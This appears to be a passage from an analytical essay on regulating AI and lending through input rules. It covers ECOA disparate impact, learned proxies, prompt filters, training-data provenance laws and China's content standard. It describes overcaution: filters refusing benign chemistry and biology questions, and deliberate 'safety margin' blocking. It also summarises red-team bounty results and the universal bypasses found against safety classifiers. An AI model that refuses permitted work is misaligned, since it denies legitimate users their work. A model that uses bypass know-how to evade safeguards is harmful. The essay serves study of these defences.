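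Opponents also point to the act's provision on punitive damages, which requires courts to consider how far a violation was intentional. If every violation were intentional, they argue, the provision would make no sense. The CFPB answers that intent comes in degrees and that even recklessness is a form of it, which seems strained. A better answer is that the act requires lenders to notify applicants of decisions, and a lender can violate that requirement by accident. The provision would therefore have a purpose even if the act prohibited only intentional discrimination.

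The act's history favours the opponents. A 1976 Senate report said courts and agencies could look at the effects of a creditor's practices, and cited *Griggs*, the 1971 employment case that established disparate impact. Two federal appeals courts later accepted disparate-impact claims under the act, though one of the decisions was set aside on other grounds. Two other appeals courts assumed, without deciding, that the act allowed such claims. The CFPB says that these decisions barely discuss the act's text, and that a committee report cannot add words that Congress left out.

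I don't think either reading is obviously right, and the CFPB's view doesn't settle the matter, because US courts have not had to defer to an agency's interpretation of a statute since 2024. It remains unclear whether courts will agree with the CFPB, according to Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026).

### What still applies, and the lawsuits

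The 2015 decision still governs housing, so a mortgage applicant can bring a disparate-impact claim under the Fair Housing Act. A bank that uses one model for both mortgages and car loans may now face different federal tests for the same flaw. HUD (2026), the US housing department, proposed in January to delete its regulation on disparate impact and leave the subject to the courts. That proposal was still pending in August, when HUD (2026) made another proposal, about organisations that receive its funding. Neither proposal can overturn the Supreme Court's reading of the statute.

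State law also continues to apply. Fourteen state attorneys general issued guidance in September 2026 saying they would keep enforcing federal and state civil rights protections, including in lending (Smith, 2026, *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections*).

Two lawsuits seek to overturn the credit rule. Two nonprofit groups and two consultancies filed the first in Washington on 27 May (Orrick, *Fair lending groups sue CFPB over Reg B final rule*, 2026). They argue that the rule is arbitrary and contrary to the act, and dispute the appointment of the CFPB's acting director. Mayer Brown's *CFPB Sued Over Fair Lending Rule Under Equal Credit Opportunity Act* (2026) notes that the complaint names no credit applicant whom the change has harmed, which may matter because plaintiffs in federal court must show an injury of their own. The National Urban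 League, a civil rights group, and an association of community development organisations filed the second suit in Massachusetts on 29 October (Rouzer, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, 2026). Both cases were pending at the end of October.

The consultancies allege in their complaint, NFHA (2026), that the rule has injured them because lenders have reduced or ended their demand for fair-lending work. They have an interest in saying so, but the claim fits what Black and colleagues heard in interviews, that government supervision keeps lenders' testing programs going.

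### A proxy that nobody chose

Without an effects test, the woman refused a car loan has to rely on the new commentary. Suppose her expert shows that the model infers applicants' sex from their purchases and lowers the scores of those it classes as women. This proxy use should satisfy the requirement that a criterion function as a proxy. She must also show that somebody designed or applied the criterion intending to disadvantage women, but nobody designed this criterion, which emerged in training because it reduced the model's errors.

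If the lender never checked what the model had learned, she probably loses. The case is harder if the lender checked, found that the model was inferring sex, and used the model anyway. Two Supreme Court decisions from the 1970s support different answers to that case.

In *Feeney* (1979), the court upheld a Massachusetts law that gave veterans preference for public jobs, although nearly all veterans were men. Legislators knew that the law would hurt women, but discriminatory intent required that they pass it "because of" that harm, not merely "in spite of" it. The lender could likewise say that it kept the learned feature because the feature predicts default, in spite of the harm to women.

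In *Manhart* (1978), a city department made female employees pay more into their pensions than men because women live longer on average. The court held that this was sex discrimination, even though the statistics were correct and the department meant no insult. If the model's learned feature amounts to sex, the lender is in much the same position as the department and can't defend using the feature by showing that it is accurate.

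The outcome would therefore depend on whether a court regards a learned stand-in as sex or as a neutral criterion. *Feeney* was a constitutional case and *Manhart* an employment case, so neither decides the question for credit. The wording of the new commentary favours the lender, because it starts from criteria that are neutral on their face, as a list of purchases is. According to another part of the commentary, scoring systems generally "treat all applicants objectively and thus avoid problems of disparate treatment". That is a fair description of a handwritten scorecard with no line for sex, but applying it to a trained model assumes what the applicant is trying to disprove.

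If courts accept the lender's reading, a model that has a column for sex could be illegal while one that reconstructs sex from purchases and makes almost identical decisions is legal, unless someone intended the reconstruction. Most cases would then depend on which variables the model was given, except where a lender left evidence of its motives.

The rule also gives lenders a reason not to test their models for learned proxies. Under the effects test, a lender that never examined its results was still liable for them. Now a test that reveals a learned proxy may create the only evidence that the lender knew about it. Correcting the model carries some risk too, because the commentary covers proxies intended to give a group an advantage, and a man might claim that an adjustment to help women used one. Some lenders asked the CFPB to confirm that they could keep estimating applicants' demographic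 groups to check their compliance. The CFPB declined, saying that the necessary guidance would be too detailed for a regulation.

Results still matter, however. Industry commenters wanted the rule to say that statistical gaps alone can never establish disparate treatment, but the CFPB left that question to the courts. A large, unexplained gap may help persuade a judge that a lender discriminated on purpose.

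The CFPB is concerned that an effects test pushes lenders to consider race or sex when they design their policies, in order to avoid a gap between groups. This is a real drawback, since nobody can measure or narrow such a gap without considering the groups. But a lender can use data on applicants' sex to choose between two models without giving either model that data, as in the car-loan example. Whether this counts as treating people differently is disputed.

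### The defence that HUD abandoned

HUD's 2019 proposal kept disparate-impact claims but would have given companies three ways to defeat a claim about a model. First, a lender could have disclosed the model's main inputs and shown that the model predicted credit risk and that no input was a close substitute for a protected trait. Alternatively, it could have shown that a recognised outside supplier had produced the model, or that a neutral expert had validated the model and found no close proxies among its inputs.

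The first defence would have turned a test of outputs back into a rule about inputs. If the 25 weak clues described earlier pointed to race instead of age, a mortgage lender using them could list them all honestly and show that none is a close proxy for race. The lender would have a good chance of winning even if its model identified applicants' race 85 percent of the time and priced loans accordingly.

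In one respect, though, the 2019 proposal was stricter on lenders than the 2026 credit rule. A lender whose model used a close proxy would have lost this defence even if no one had intended it, and the lender would have had to produce the evidence. Under the credit rule, the applicant has to prove both the proxy and the intention.

HUD said it received about 45,758 comments on the proposal. It dropped the defence based on inputs from the final version, which a federal court in Massachusetts blocked before it took effect. In 2023 HUD restored its earlier rule, which it now proposes to delete.

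### Laws that name an input

Some recent laws still restrict particular inputs. Since 1 January 2026, an amendment to the Illinois Human Rights Act has forbidden employers "to use zip codes as a proxy for protected classes" in hiring, promotion and other employment decisions. The same sentence forbids them to use AI that has the effect of discriminating against employees on the basis of those classes.

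The ban on zip codes would do little by itself, because an applicant's school, previous workplaces and commuting distance can together reveal roughly where they live. The words "as a proxy" also leave it unclear whether an employer breaks the law by using zip codes only to estimate commuting time. But the clause about effects covers a model that has the same effect using other inputs, and it doesn't mention intent. An inspector can still use the zip-code clause for a quick check, but passing that check doesn't prove that the system is fair.

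The EU's new consumer credit directive, which member states had to apply from 20 November 2026, bars lenders from using social networks or the special categories of data in EU privacy law to assess whether someone can repay. The special categories include ethnic origin, religion, health, sexual orientation and trade union membership. They do not include sex or age, so this ban does not cover them, but the directive separately prohibits discrimination on those grounds.

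The ban on using social network data is an input rule with a good chance of working, at least if its purpose is privacy. The harm is that a lender reads people's posts. Those posts come from an easily identified source, and an inspector can check whether the lender collects them. If the lender stops collecting them, the harm ends, whatever the model learns from other data.

The ban on using special categories of data is harder to apply because other data can reveal them. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice held that publishing the name of an official's partner could amount to processing data about sexual orientation, because readers could infer the official's orientation from the name. If courts apply the same reasoning to credit, the ban may extend to ordinary records that reveal a special category indirectly. Yet the directive also requires lenders to assess applicants' income and expenses,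 and a month of bank payments can reveal an applicant's health or trade union membership through a pharmacy bill or a union subscription.

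## Filters on prompts

A regulator can check a lender's variables one at a time because each has a name, but nobody can list in advance everything people will type to a chatbot. A prompt filter therefore has to check each request as it arrives and, usually within moments, block it if it is forbidden or let the model answer.

### Word lists, classifiers and judges

The simplest filter is a list of forbidden words. Anyone can read the list and see what it blocks. But it blocks a word regardless of why someone used it. If the list includes "poison", it blocks that word even from a crime novelist or a parent whose child has swallowed something. It also misses every dangerous question that contains no listed word.

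Most filters are now small language models trained as classifiers. They learn from examples labelled harmful or harmless, so they can respond to the meaning of a whole request. How well they work depends largely on the labels. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), which describes one such classifier, argues that broad categories such as violence or self-harm identify a topic but not the boundary between harmful and legitimate requests, since each category contains both. The classifier's developers therefore write rules for both sides of the boundary before generating any training examples. The rules for permitted content cover uses such as journalism, victim support and legal discussion.

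A classifier is also a trained model with learned features. Its developers can't tell what it will block by inspecting it, so to check this kind of input rule, they have to test the filter's outputs by running it on many requests and counting its mistakes.

A third design gives a language model a written policy and asks it to judge each conversation. The company can then change the policy without retraining anything. The policies can be long. In *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026), the harassment rules alone run to more than 300 lines, and the judge reads all of them for every conversation. OpenAI describes a judge of this kind in *Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard* and notes that it can be slow and expensive, and that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples may still be more accurate.

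| Filter | Responds to | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Word list | Listed words and phrases | Ignores meaning |
| Trained classifier | Patterns learned from labelled examples | Unreliable on requests unlike its examples |
| Language model as judge | The text, compared with a written policy | Slow, and limited by its own understanding |

None of the three knows anything about the user beyond what the text reveals, unless the company supplies it.

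### What the prompt leaves out

The argument behind input rules applies to a prompt filter only if all harm comes from harmful requests, those requests arrive only in the prompt, and the filter can recognise them. Each of these assumptions is doubtful for a modern language model.

The harm is usually in the answer. Someone who asks which cleaning products are dangerous together might receive a warning or instructions for mixing them, and a filter applied only to the question can't determine which. Models can also cause harm that nobody requested. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Fable and the State of AI* (2026) argues that there is no way to stop models from incidentally causing harm while they complete benign tasks. OpenAI's September 2026 safety overview of GPT-6 Astra likewise describes severe cases in which the risk comes from the broader context and nobody explicitly requests anything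 harmful.

Recognising a harmful request is hard because the same words can be innocent or harmful depending on who writes them. Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests sent to its model Claude Fable 5 into four groups: prohibited, high-risk dual use, low-risk dual use and benign. The second group includes breaking into a network to test its defences, which is ordinary work for a security firm with the owner's permission and a crime without it. Anthropic says the two cases differ in who is doing the work and under what authorisation. A user can claim in the prompt to have permission, but the filter can't check whether that is true.

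In biology, too, harmless and harmful requests can look alike. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives the example of captopril, a drug for high blood pressure that scientists developed by isolating the components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. Researchers who make live vaccines have to grow the pathogen they want to prevent. A better classifier can learn finer distinctions between requests, but it can't detect a difference in intention that doesn't show in the text.

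Many models now work as agents that browse the web, answer email and make purchases. Much of what they read comes from outside the prompt, so a premise that was reasonable for simple chatbots, that everything arrives in the prompt, no longer holds. If a user asks an agent to sort an inbox, the agent may read hundreds of messages from strangers, any of which may contain instructions the user never gave. A filter on the user's request checks only the harmless request to sort the inbox, not the messages.

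The company can filter everything the agent reads, but the false alarms add up. Suppose a filter wrongly flags 0.1 percent of harmless documents and an agent reads 200 of them for one task. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.999^200, or about 18 percent. The filter would interrupt nearly one in five of these tasks, even though it would seldom interrupt someone asking single questions.

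### Rare harm and false alarms

Even for single questions, a filter with low error rates can be wrong about nearly every request it flags. Suppose that 1 request in 100,000 is harmful, and that the filter catches 95 percent of harmful requests and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of harmless ones. Ten million requests would then divide roughly as follows.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
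| Harmful | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Harmless | 10,000 | 9,989,900 | 9,999,900 |
| Total | 10,095 | 9,989,905 | 10,000,000 |

Only 95 of the 10,095 flagged requests, or 0.94 percent, are harmful. Catching all 100 harmful requests would raise that share only to 0.99 percent. For half of the flags to be correct, the filter would have to make fewer than one false alarm per 100,000 harmless requests.

Of the requests that pass the filter, only 5 in nearly 10 million are harmful, or about 1 in 2 million, compared with 1 in 100,000 before filtering. A request that passes is therefore twenty times less likely to be harmful, so the filter does not give false assurance in the way that the inspection of trained lending models did. But this calculation assumes that the filter catches 95 percent of the harmful requests people actually send. Developers measure detection on attacks they know about, and people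 who want to get past a filter look for requests it misses.

The company's response to a flag should depend on how often flags are wrong. Refusing to answer 10,000 innocent people is a nuisance, but reporting them to the police would be indefensible. When one of Fable 5's filters flags a request, the system passes it to a less capable model, so most people still get some answer.

An average false alarm rate can also hide a much higher rate in one subject. If chemistry makes up 1 percent of harmless requests and all the false alarms fall there, a filter with an overall rate of 0.1 percent blocks 10 percent of harmless chemistry questions. Something like this happened to Fable 5. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that it scored 93.18 percent on a test of graduate-level science questions, but only 55.56 percent when the testers counted refusals as failures.

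### When the model understands more than the filter

A filter has to run on every request, so companies want it to be cheap and usually make it much smaller than the model it guards. As a result, the model can interpret some prompts that the filter can't. The filter is like a clerk with no training in chemistry who inspects a chemist's letters. The clerk will stop a letter that openly discusses explosives, but won't understand some of the others. The clerk can let these through and miss some dangerous ones, or stop them all and hold up most of the chemist's legitimate work.

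The size of the gap seems to matter most when someone is trying to get past the filter. On two public sets of moderation examples, the smaller version of OpenAI's judge, with about 20 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), did as well as one six times larger. But Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) trained filters of five sizes for *Constitutional Classifiers* and found that the larger ones consistently caught more deliberate attempts at evasion.

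Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) formalized the capability gap as a theorem in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*. They assume that the filter runs much faster than the model, can't examine the model's internal workings, and must accept nearly all harmless prompts, of which there are a great many. They also make the standard cryptographic assumption that some puzzles are quick to set but take a long, fixed amount of computation to solve. Under these assumptions, they prove that for some model there is a supply of harmful prompts that no such filter can tell from harmless ones.

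The theorem shows that such a model can exist, but not that any particular chatbot is like it, and Ball and colleagues accept that the model in their proof may behave in a contrived way. In a later version, *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2026) argue that a filter imposed from outside, by a regulator for example, should work with any model, so one counterexample is enough. This is a good argument against treating a filter as a guarantee. But if safety means an acceptably low risk, it doesn't support their broader conclusion that filters outside the model cannot achieve safety, because the theorem gives no failure rate for the models people use.

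They also prove that filters on answers have limits, even if the filter has more computing power than the model. The proof depends on harm that neither the filter nor the model can measure directly. They suggest the example of a complex business plan that subtly leads a company to exclude certain clients. They note that an output filter is trivial to build where harm is easy to recognise in the answer. Unlike a prompt filter, which can fail because it can't work out what the request means, an output filter can fail because nobody yet knows what the answer will do.

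In June 2026, NIST, the US standards agency, announced a related proof by Apostol Vassilev. He adapted the logic that Kurt Gödel used in 1931 to show the limits of mathematical rule systems, and concluded that no finite set of guardrails withstands every possible prompt. The proof does not show how to find the prompts that get past the guardrails. Vassilev recommends that companies keep searching for weaknesses, update their filters, and plan to limit the damage when a filter fails.

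### Anthropic's constitutional classifiers

Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic built two filters solely to stop the company's Claude models from helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They began with a "constitution", a set of plain-language rules describing forbidden and permitted content. The rules permit explaining high-school chemistry, for example, but not explaining how to purify restricted chemicals. A language model then wrote training examples of both kinds of content.

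One filter checks the prompt before the model answers, and the other checks the answer as the model writes it. After each word or word fragment, the second filter estimates whether the complete answer will be harmful, and it can stop the answer partway.

The team invited 405 outsiders to attack a prototype, and about 183 took an active part. It offered up to $15,000 for a universal bypass, a single approach that works on nearly all questions in a domain. In more than 3,000 hours, nobody submitted one that drew out answers to all ten test questions with even half the detail an unguarded model would give. But the prototype also refused about 44 percent of ordinary traffic, which is too much for a commercial product.

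On a sample of prompts from this exercise, attacks succeeded about 14 percent of the time against a model protected only by its safety training. Adding the prompt filter reduced this to 2 percent, and then adding the answer filter reduced it to 0.5 percent. This is strong evidence that a prompt filter can be useful, but it does not show that the prompt filter is more important than the answer filter, because an answer filter added first might have stopped many of the same attacks.

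A more practical version, aimed at chemical weapons, was tested on a harder set of attacks, all of which had worked on a model without safety training. The filters cut the attacks' success rate from 86 percent to 4.4 percent. They also raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000 ordinary ones, and increased the computing required by 23.7 percent. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that a bounty programme for the first generation found one universal bypass.

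Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, traced some of the remaining failures to keeping the two filters separate. An answer can look harmless on its own but dangerous when read with the question. "Double the amount and leave it overnight" might be advice about bread dough or about something lethal, and a filter that checks only the answer can't distinguish the two. Their successor system therefore uses an "exchange" filter, which first assesses the prompt and then monitors the answer in the context of that prompt.

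This filter needs more compute, so the team put one that needs less in front of it. In the final design, the first stage is a probe that reads the guarded model's activations, which the model computes anyway. The probe passes about 5.5 percent of traffic to a separate classifier, and the system combines their scores. The two tend to make different mistakes, so together they catch more than either does alone.

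In the table, a bypass is high-risk if it got the model to answer more than five of eight test questions in at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| Design | High-risk bypasses | Attempts | Traffic refused | Added computing (first design = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer filters | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Exchange filter | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% | 150 |
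| Two exchange filters in sequence | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% | 28 |
| Activation probe, then classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The clearest result is the saving in computing. Anthropic estimates that the final design adds roughly 1 percent. The company also reports that refusals fell 87 percent, from 0.38 percent in 2025 to 0.05 percent, but they fell by about a third when compared with the version of the older design in the table.

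The evidence of better protection is weaker because the counts are small. At the first design's rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced about four high-risk bypasses. If attempts were independent, a system no better than the first would produce one bypass or none about one time in nine. Nobody in the bounty programme found a universal bypass of the third design, but experts outside it did, using automated tools and considerable effort.

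The final design also falls outside the main theorem of Ball and colleagues, which covers filters that cannot examine the model's internals. A probe that uses the model's activations narrows the capability gap, because it draws on what the model has computed about the text. This suggests why a first stage that uses so little compute can work, though it doesn't prove that the design is secure.

The successor can still stop a request before the model answers, but much of its advantage comes from checking the output, so it is no longer purely an input rule.

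### Filters in use in 2026

AI companies describe their filters in system cards, the reports they publish with new models. The card that Anthropic (2026) published in June covers one model released in two forms. Claude Mythos 5 is the less restricted form. Claude Fable 5, the version for general use, has additional safeguards that block high-risk work in fields such as biology and cybersecurity, so what the public can do with the model depends heavily on its filters.

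Anthropic first set these filters to block almost all biology questions. In August it rewrote the constitution, retrained the classifier and reported that about 85 percent fewer biology requests were diverted to the weaker model. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to that model. In its post on redeploying Fable 5, Anthropic says it deliberately blocks some requests it knows are likely benign, as a "safety margin". This is a reasonable response to classifiers that sometimes miss dangerous requests, but it leaves legitimate users worse off.

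Anthropic redeployed Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after a bypass prompted US export controls. Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that a new classifier blocks that technique in over 99 percent of cases. This is reassuring about the known technique but provides little evidence about others.

Later cards describe finer distinctions. For Claude Opus 5, released in July, Anthropic permits users to search for security flaws in source code, which programmers write, but not in the compiled version that computers run. Anthropic also permits this for source code in Fable 5.1, which otherwise blocks the same risky exchanges as Fable 5. The distinction is a rough proxy for authorisation, because a company that maintains a program has its source code, while an outsider often has only the compiled version. The proxy is weakest for open-source software,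 because anyone can download the source code.

OpenAI also filters in stages. Cunningham and colleagues describe a system in which a fast classifier decides only whether a conversation concerns biology, and a second classifier, which uses more compute, examines those that do. This is sensible because a small model can recognise a topic much more easily than it can judge a purpose. OpenAI now judges that GPT-6 Astra has reached its "critical" threshold for cybersecurity, and says its safeguards for such a model must robustly stop malicious users.

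Some of the missing context can come from outside the prompt. Anthropic runs a verification programme that gives life science professionals access to models with more permissive biology filters. The programme establishes who is asking, which the prompt alone cannot do, but a verified person may still have bad intentions.

### The case for keeping prompt filters

A prompt filter acts before the model has produced anything, which is useful because a filter on answers can detect harmful content and still fail to stop it. During the trial of Anthropic's prototype, a software error let participants receive up to 128 more words or word fragments after the answer filter had detected harmful content. If the prompt filter had blocked those requests, the model would not have produced that text. The advantage is larger for an agent, because deleting the model's output doesn't reverse an email or a payment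 that has already been sent.

Filters also make misuse harder. The one high-risk bypass of the final design took 30 hours to find, and attacks that get through can make the model's answers less accurate. Cunningham and colleagues found that two kinds of attack lowered a model's accuracy on difficult science questions from 74 percent to 49 and 32 percent. Someone without the expertise to spot the errors gets much less from such a model.

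An attacker's task becomes even harder when a harmful project has many steps. Sharma and colleagues give the example of an attacker with a 60 percent chance of getting a detailed answer at each step, a figure based on the most successful participant in their trial. If the steps are independent, the chance of getting detailed answers to all ten is 0.6^10, or about 0.6 percent. A universal bypass would remove that protection because the steps would no longer be independent, so both Anthropic teams concentrated on finding one.

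Vassilev says the realistic aim is to make a new bypass cost more than attackers can afford. Thirty hours of skilled work will deter most people who act on impulse, but a government weapons programme can easily fund it. Anthropic cites a US intelligence assessment that several states probably maintain such programmes for biological and chemical weapons.

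## Rules about where training data came from

A prompt filter applies only after the developer has a model that could answer dangerous requests. Rules on training data apply earlier and control what the model learns from. Most of them rely on data provenance, which is the record of where the data came from, the terms it came under, and what has been done to it since.

Suppose a recruitment company trains a model on 50,000 old job applications, each labelled with the recruiter's decision. A regulator could require records of four things.

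| Subject of the record | Question about the applications | What a complete record would prove | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Origin and licence | Who supplied them, and did the applicants agree to this use? | Whether the company had permission | How the model ranks anyone |
| Content | What does each file contain? | That the model did not copy a passage from these files if none of them contains it | Whether the model can infer or compose the same thing from other text |
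| Representativeness | Do they resemble the people who will apply in future? | That the model had examples of, say, applicants over fifty | Whether recruiters treated those applicants fairly |
| Processing history | Who deleted, corrected or labelled what? | Which steps could have introduced an error | Whether the error changed the model's decisions |

A company can follow the rules about where its training data came from and still build an unfair model, because fully documented applications may contain twenty years of prejudice. It could also build a fair model from applications it had no right to use.

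Nobody can read 50,000 applications and work out how a model trained on them will treat the next one, even though the full dataset and the exact training procedure together determine the model in principle. An inspector with a complete record of both could train a copy of the model and try it on test cases, but that would be a test of the model's outputs.

### When using the data is itself the wrong

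Some harms don't depend on how the model behaves. Suppose a patient tells a hospital not to use her scans for research, and the hospital trains a diagnostic model on them anyway. Even if the model works well and never reveals anything about her, the hospital has wronged her, and an accurate record of the training data is enough to prove it.

The argument behind input rules works here. Its first premise is that the harm occurs only if the system draws on the forbidden item, which is true by definition in this case because drawing on the item is the harm. The scans are also separate files that someone can list. If the hospital deletes them and trains again, it stops using them, even if the new model makes the same diagnoses. Deleting age achieves much less for a lender if its decisions stay the same.

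The third premise, that an inspector can recognise the items, can still fail. A pirated novel may appear in a huge web scrape under another title or in fragments. But the difficulty is in searching the data, and better search methods can reduce it.

Copyright law has a similar structure, although courts disagree about when training on a protected work is unlawful. Law360's *Meta AI Order Offers Novel Question For 9th Circ., Authors Say* reports that a federal judge in California found it fair for Meta to train its AI on 13 authors' books without their consent. The authors asked for permission to appeal, citing conflicting rulings. When US courts decide whether a use is fair, they also consider its effect on the market for the original, so the model's output can matter. But an author first has to show that the company used the book, and the natural evidence is a record of the training data.

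Privacy harms can come from how training data was obtained or from what a model outputs. Training on someone's medical file without consent is wrong whatever the model does. A shop's model that infers from a customer's purchases that she is pregnant harms her through its output, and could do so even if everyone in the training data had consented. Complete consent records are therefore almost no evidence that a model won't cause this second kind of harm.

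### What developers have to publish

Article 53 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content they used for training. They must also have a policy for complying with copyright law, including respecting authors' and publishers' reservations of rights.

The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes the compulsory template for that summary. The template covers public and private datasets, scraped websites, data from users, synthetic (computer-generated) data and the removal of illegal content. Developers must list the top 10 percent of the internet domains they scraped. Small and medium-sized companies need to list only the top 5 percent or 1,000 domains, whichever is lower. The duty began on 2 August 2025 for new models, and developers of older models have until 2 August 2027 to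 comply. The Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce the duty since 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The summary is meant to help people such as copyright holders exercise their rights. If a large developer scraped two million domains, its list would include 200,000 of them. An illustrator who finds her website there has good evidence that the developer copied something from it. If she doesn't find it, she has learned little, because it may be among the 1.8 million scraped domains that the list omits.

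*Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) reports that an exhaustive search found only five summaries of training content published by 12 January 2026. None came from the major developers, many of which had released updated models. Enforcement may improve compliance. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent developers its first formal questions on 24 August.

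California's AB 2013 has applied since 1 January 2026 and covers generative AI systems released to Californians since 2022. Developers must publish a high-level summary on 12 topics, including the sources or owners of the datasets, the number of data points, the dates of collection, any cleaning, and whether the data include copyrighted material or personal information (Popular AI, 2026, *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*). The law does not expressly require a searchable list of works, and it exempts some systems for security, aviation and defence. It sets no penalty of its own, and the state would probably enforce it through its unfair competition law.

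Elon Musk's company xAI, now called SpaceXAI, argues that the law violates the First Amendment by compelling speech. In March 2026, a federal judge refused to block the law. The court heard the company's appeal on 18 November but had not ruled by 28 November, so the law remains in force. According to Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws*, legal experts fear that a broad ruling could endanger other AI transparency laws.

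The judge reasoned that the disclosures help the public decide which model to use or rely on, according to a passage quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog. It is harder for a summary to do this than to help an illustrator trace her drawings. Popular AI describes OpenAI's disclosure as a set of broad groups: public material, data from partners, information from users and human trainers, and synthetic data. Many competing developers could truthfully publish much the same list whether or not their models were reliable, so it can't help the public choose between them.

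### China's limits on content

China's main standard for generative AI combines rules on data with a test of the finished model. The Standardization Administration of China's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025) took effect on 1 November 2025. It mainly concerns services that could shape public opinion or mobilise people, and it supports their official registration. It is recommended rather than mandatory, according to the website Tech Jacks Solutions.

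The standard lists 31 types of risk, and material in 29 of them counts as "illegal and unhealthy information" when developers check their training data. *Translation Snapshot Chinese Generative AI Safety Standards* (2025), from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says an earlier draft focused on content the Communist Party finds objectionable, from pornography and defamation to criticism of the party's monopoly on power.

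| Stage | What the developer must do | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Before collecting from a source | Check a random sample | Reject the source if over 5% is illegal or unhealthy |
| After collecting | Check another random sample | Don't train on the source if over 5% is illegal or unhealthy |
| Before training | Filter all the data, for example with keywords, classifiers or manual spot checks | At least 10,000 entries in the keyword library |
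| When labelling data for safety training | Have a reviewer approve each item | At least one reviewer per item |
| Once the model works | Check a sample of its output | At least 90% free of all 31 risks, with a bank of at least 2,000 test questions |

The sizes of the keyword library and question bank come from Tech Jacks Solutions, and the other figures from the standard itself.

Suppose a company wants to train on a forum with a million posts, 4 percent of which are prohibited. The forum is within a 5 percent limit, yet it contains 40,000 prohibited posts. If the company's filter catches 95 percent of those, 2,000 remain. Sampling can also let through sources that exceed the limit. If the company checks a random sample of 100 posts, a source that is 6 percent prohibited would pass about 44 percent of the time, because the sample would contain five or fewer prohibited posts. With a sample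 of 1,000, it would pass about 10 percent of the time.

Larger samples and better filters would fix those errors, but they wouldn't prevent every prohibited answer. A model trained without any defamatory posts about a particular official can still write one by combining her name with patterns of accusation learned from ordinary sentences. The second premise behind input rules is therefore wrong, because a model's output can be harmful even when no item on the list is. Removing prohibited posts probably makes prohibited answers rarer, but nobody can calculate how often they will occur from a 5 percent limit on the data.

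The question bank measures that directly. Its questions can draw risky answers from the model, so a 90 percent threshold is more demanding than it would be for everyday questions. It is still lenient, because a model asked all 2,000 questions could give 200 answers containing a listed risk and pass. A developer can't safely get a high score by making the model refuse everything, because the model must answer every question except those that are obviously extreme or obviously invite illegal content, which it must refuse.

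The standard also suggests that developers use a question bank to improve the model and then test it again. This is sensible, but if they retest with the same questions, a better score may partly reflect practice on them.

Other parts of the standard deal with permission. Developers must follow open-source licences, keep records of the data they collect themselves, and respect technical signals that mark content as off-limits to crawlers. They need a valid contract for purchased data, and they can't use it if the seller can't vouch for its source, quality and safety. They also need people's consent before training on personal information, and separate consent if the information is sensitive. These requirements would be worthwhile even if they had no effect on the model's answers. CSET finds it unclear how far Chinese companies will follow the standards while they rush to develop new models.

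### Representative data and unfair results

Representativeness is most prominent in the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, which include those used for credit scoring and recruitment. The European Commission's *Article 10* requires data for training and testing to be relevant, "sufficiently representative" and as free of errors as possible. It also covers the other three subjects. Developers must consider the data's origin, the original purpose of collecting any personal data, and steps such as labelling and cleaning. They must state what they assume the data measure, and look for biases that could lead to illegal discrimination. For a system that involves no training, such as the handwritten scorecard, the article applies only to the data used for testing.

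None of these duties are in force yet. They were due to begin on 2 August 2026, but the EU fast-tracked an amendment that took effect six days before that date, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Under artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 113*, they now start on 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit and recruitment, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

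Ceccon and colleagues tested whether a model treats a group badly when the training data contain few of its members, using the same datasets as in their study of altered labels. They removed some or all of the disadvantaged group from the training data but kept it in the test data. In a separate test, they left the group in the training data and changed a fifth of its favourable labels to unfavourable ones. The table shows the resulting gap between the groups in how often the model correctly identified favourable cases.

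| Data | Trait | Original training data | Disadvantaged group left out | A fifth of its favourable labels changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income records | Gender | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Income records | Marital status | 0.36 | 0.29 | 0.43 |
| Reoffending records | Ethnicity | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.21 |
| Local crime rates | Ethnicity | 0.33 | 0.28 | 0.39 |
| Employment records | Ethnicity | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
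| German credit records | Age | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.10 |
| Chest X-rays | Gender | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| Photographs of skin conditions | Skin type | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.16 |

Leaving the group out entirely added less than 0.01 to the gap on average, while changing a fifth of its favourable labels added 0.06. The main exception is gender in the income data, where removing all the women raised the gap from 0.08 to 0.21. Removing 80 percent of them raised it only to 0.09, so a fairly small number of women was enough to prevent most of the increase.

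This is probably because the inputs often predict the outcome in much the same way for both groups. If missed payments predict default for both younger and older borrowers, a model can learn this from the younger ones. When the relationship differs between groups, as with college attendance in Gillis's example, the model needs data from both.

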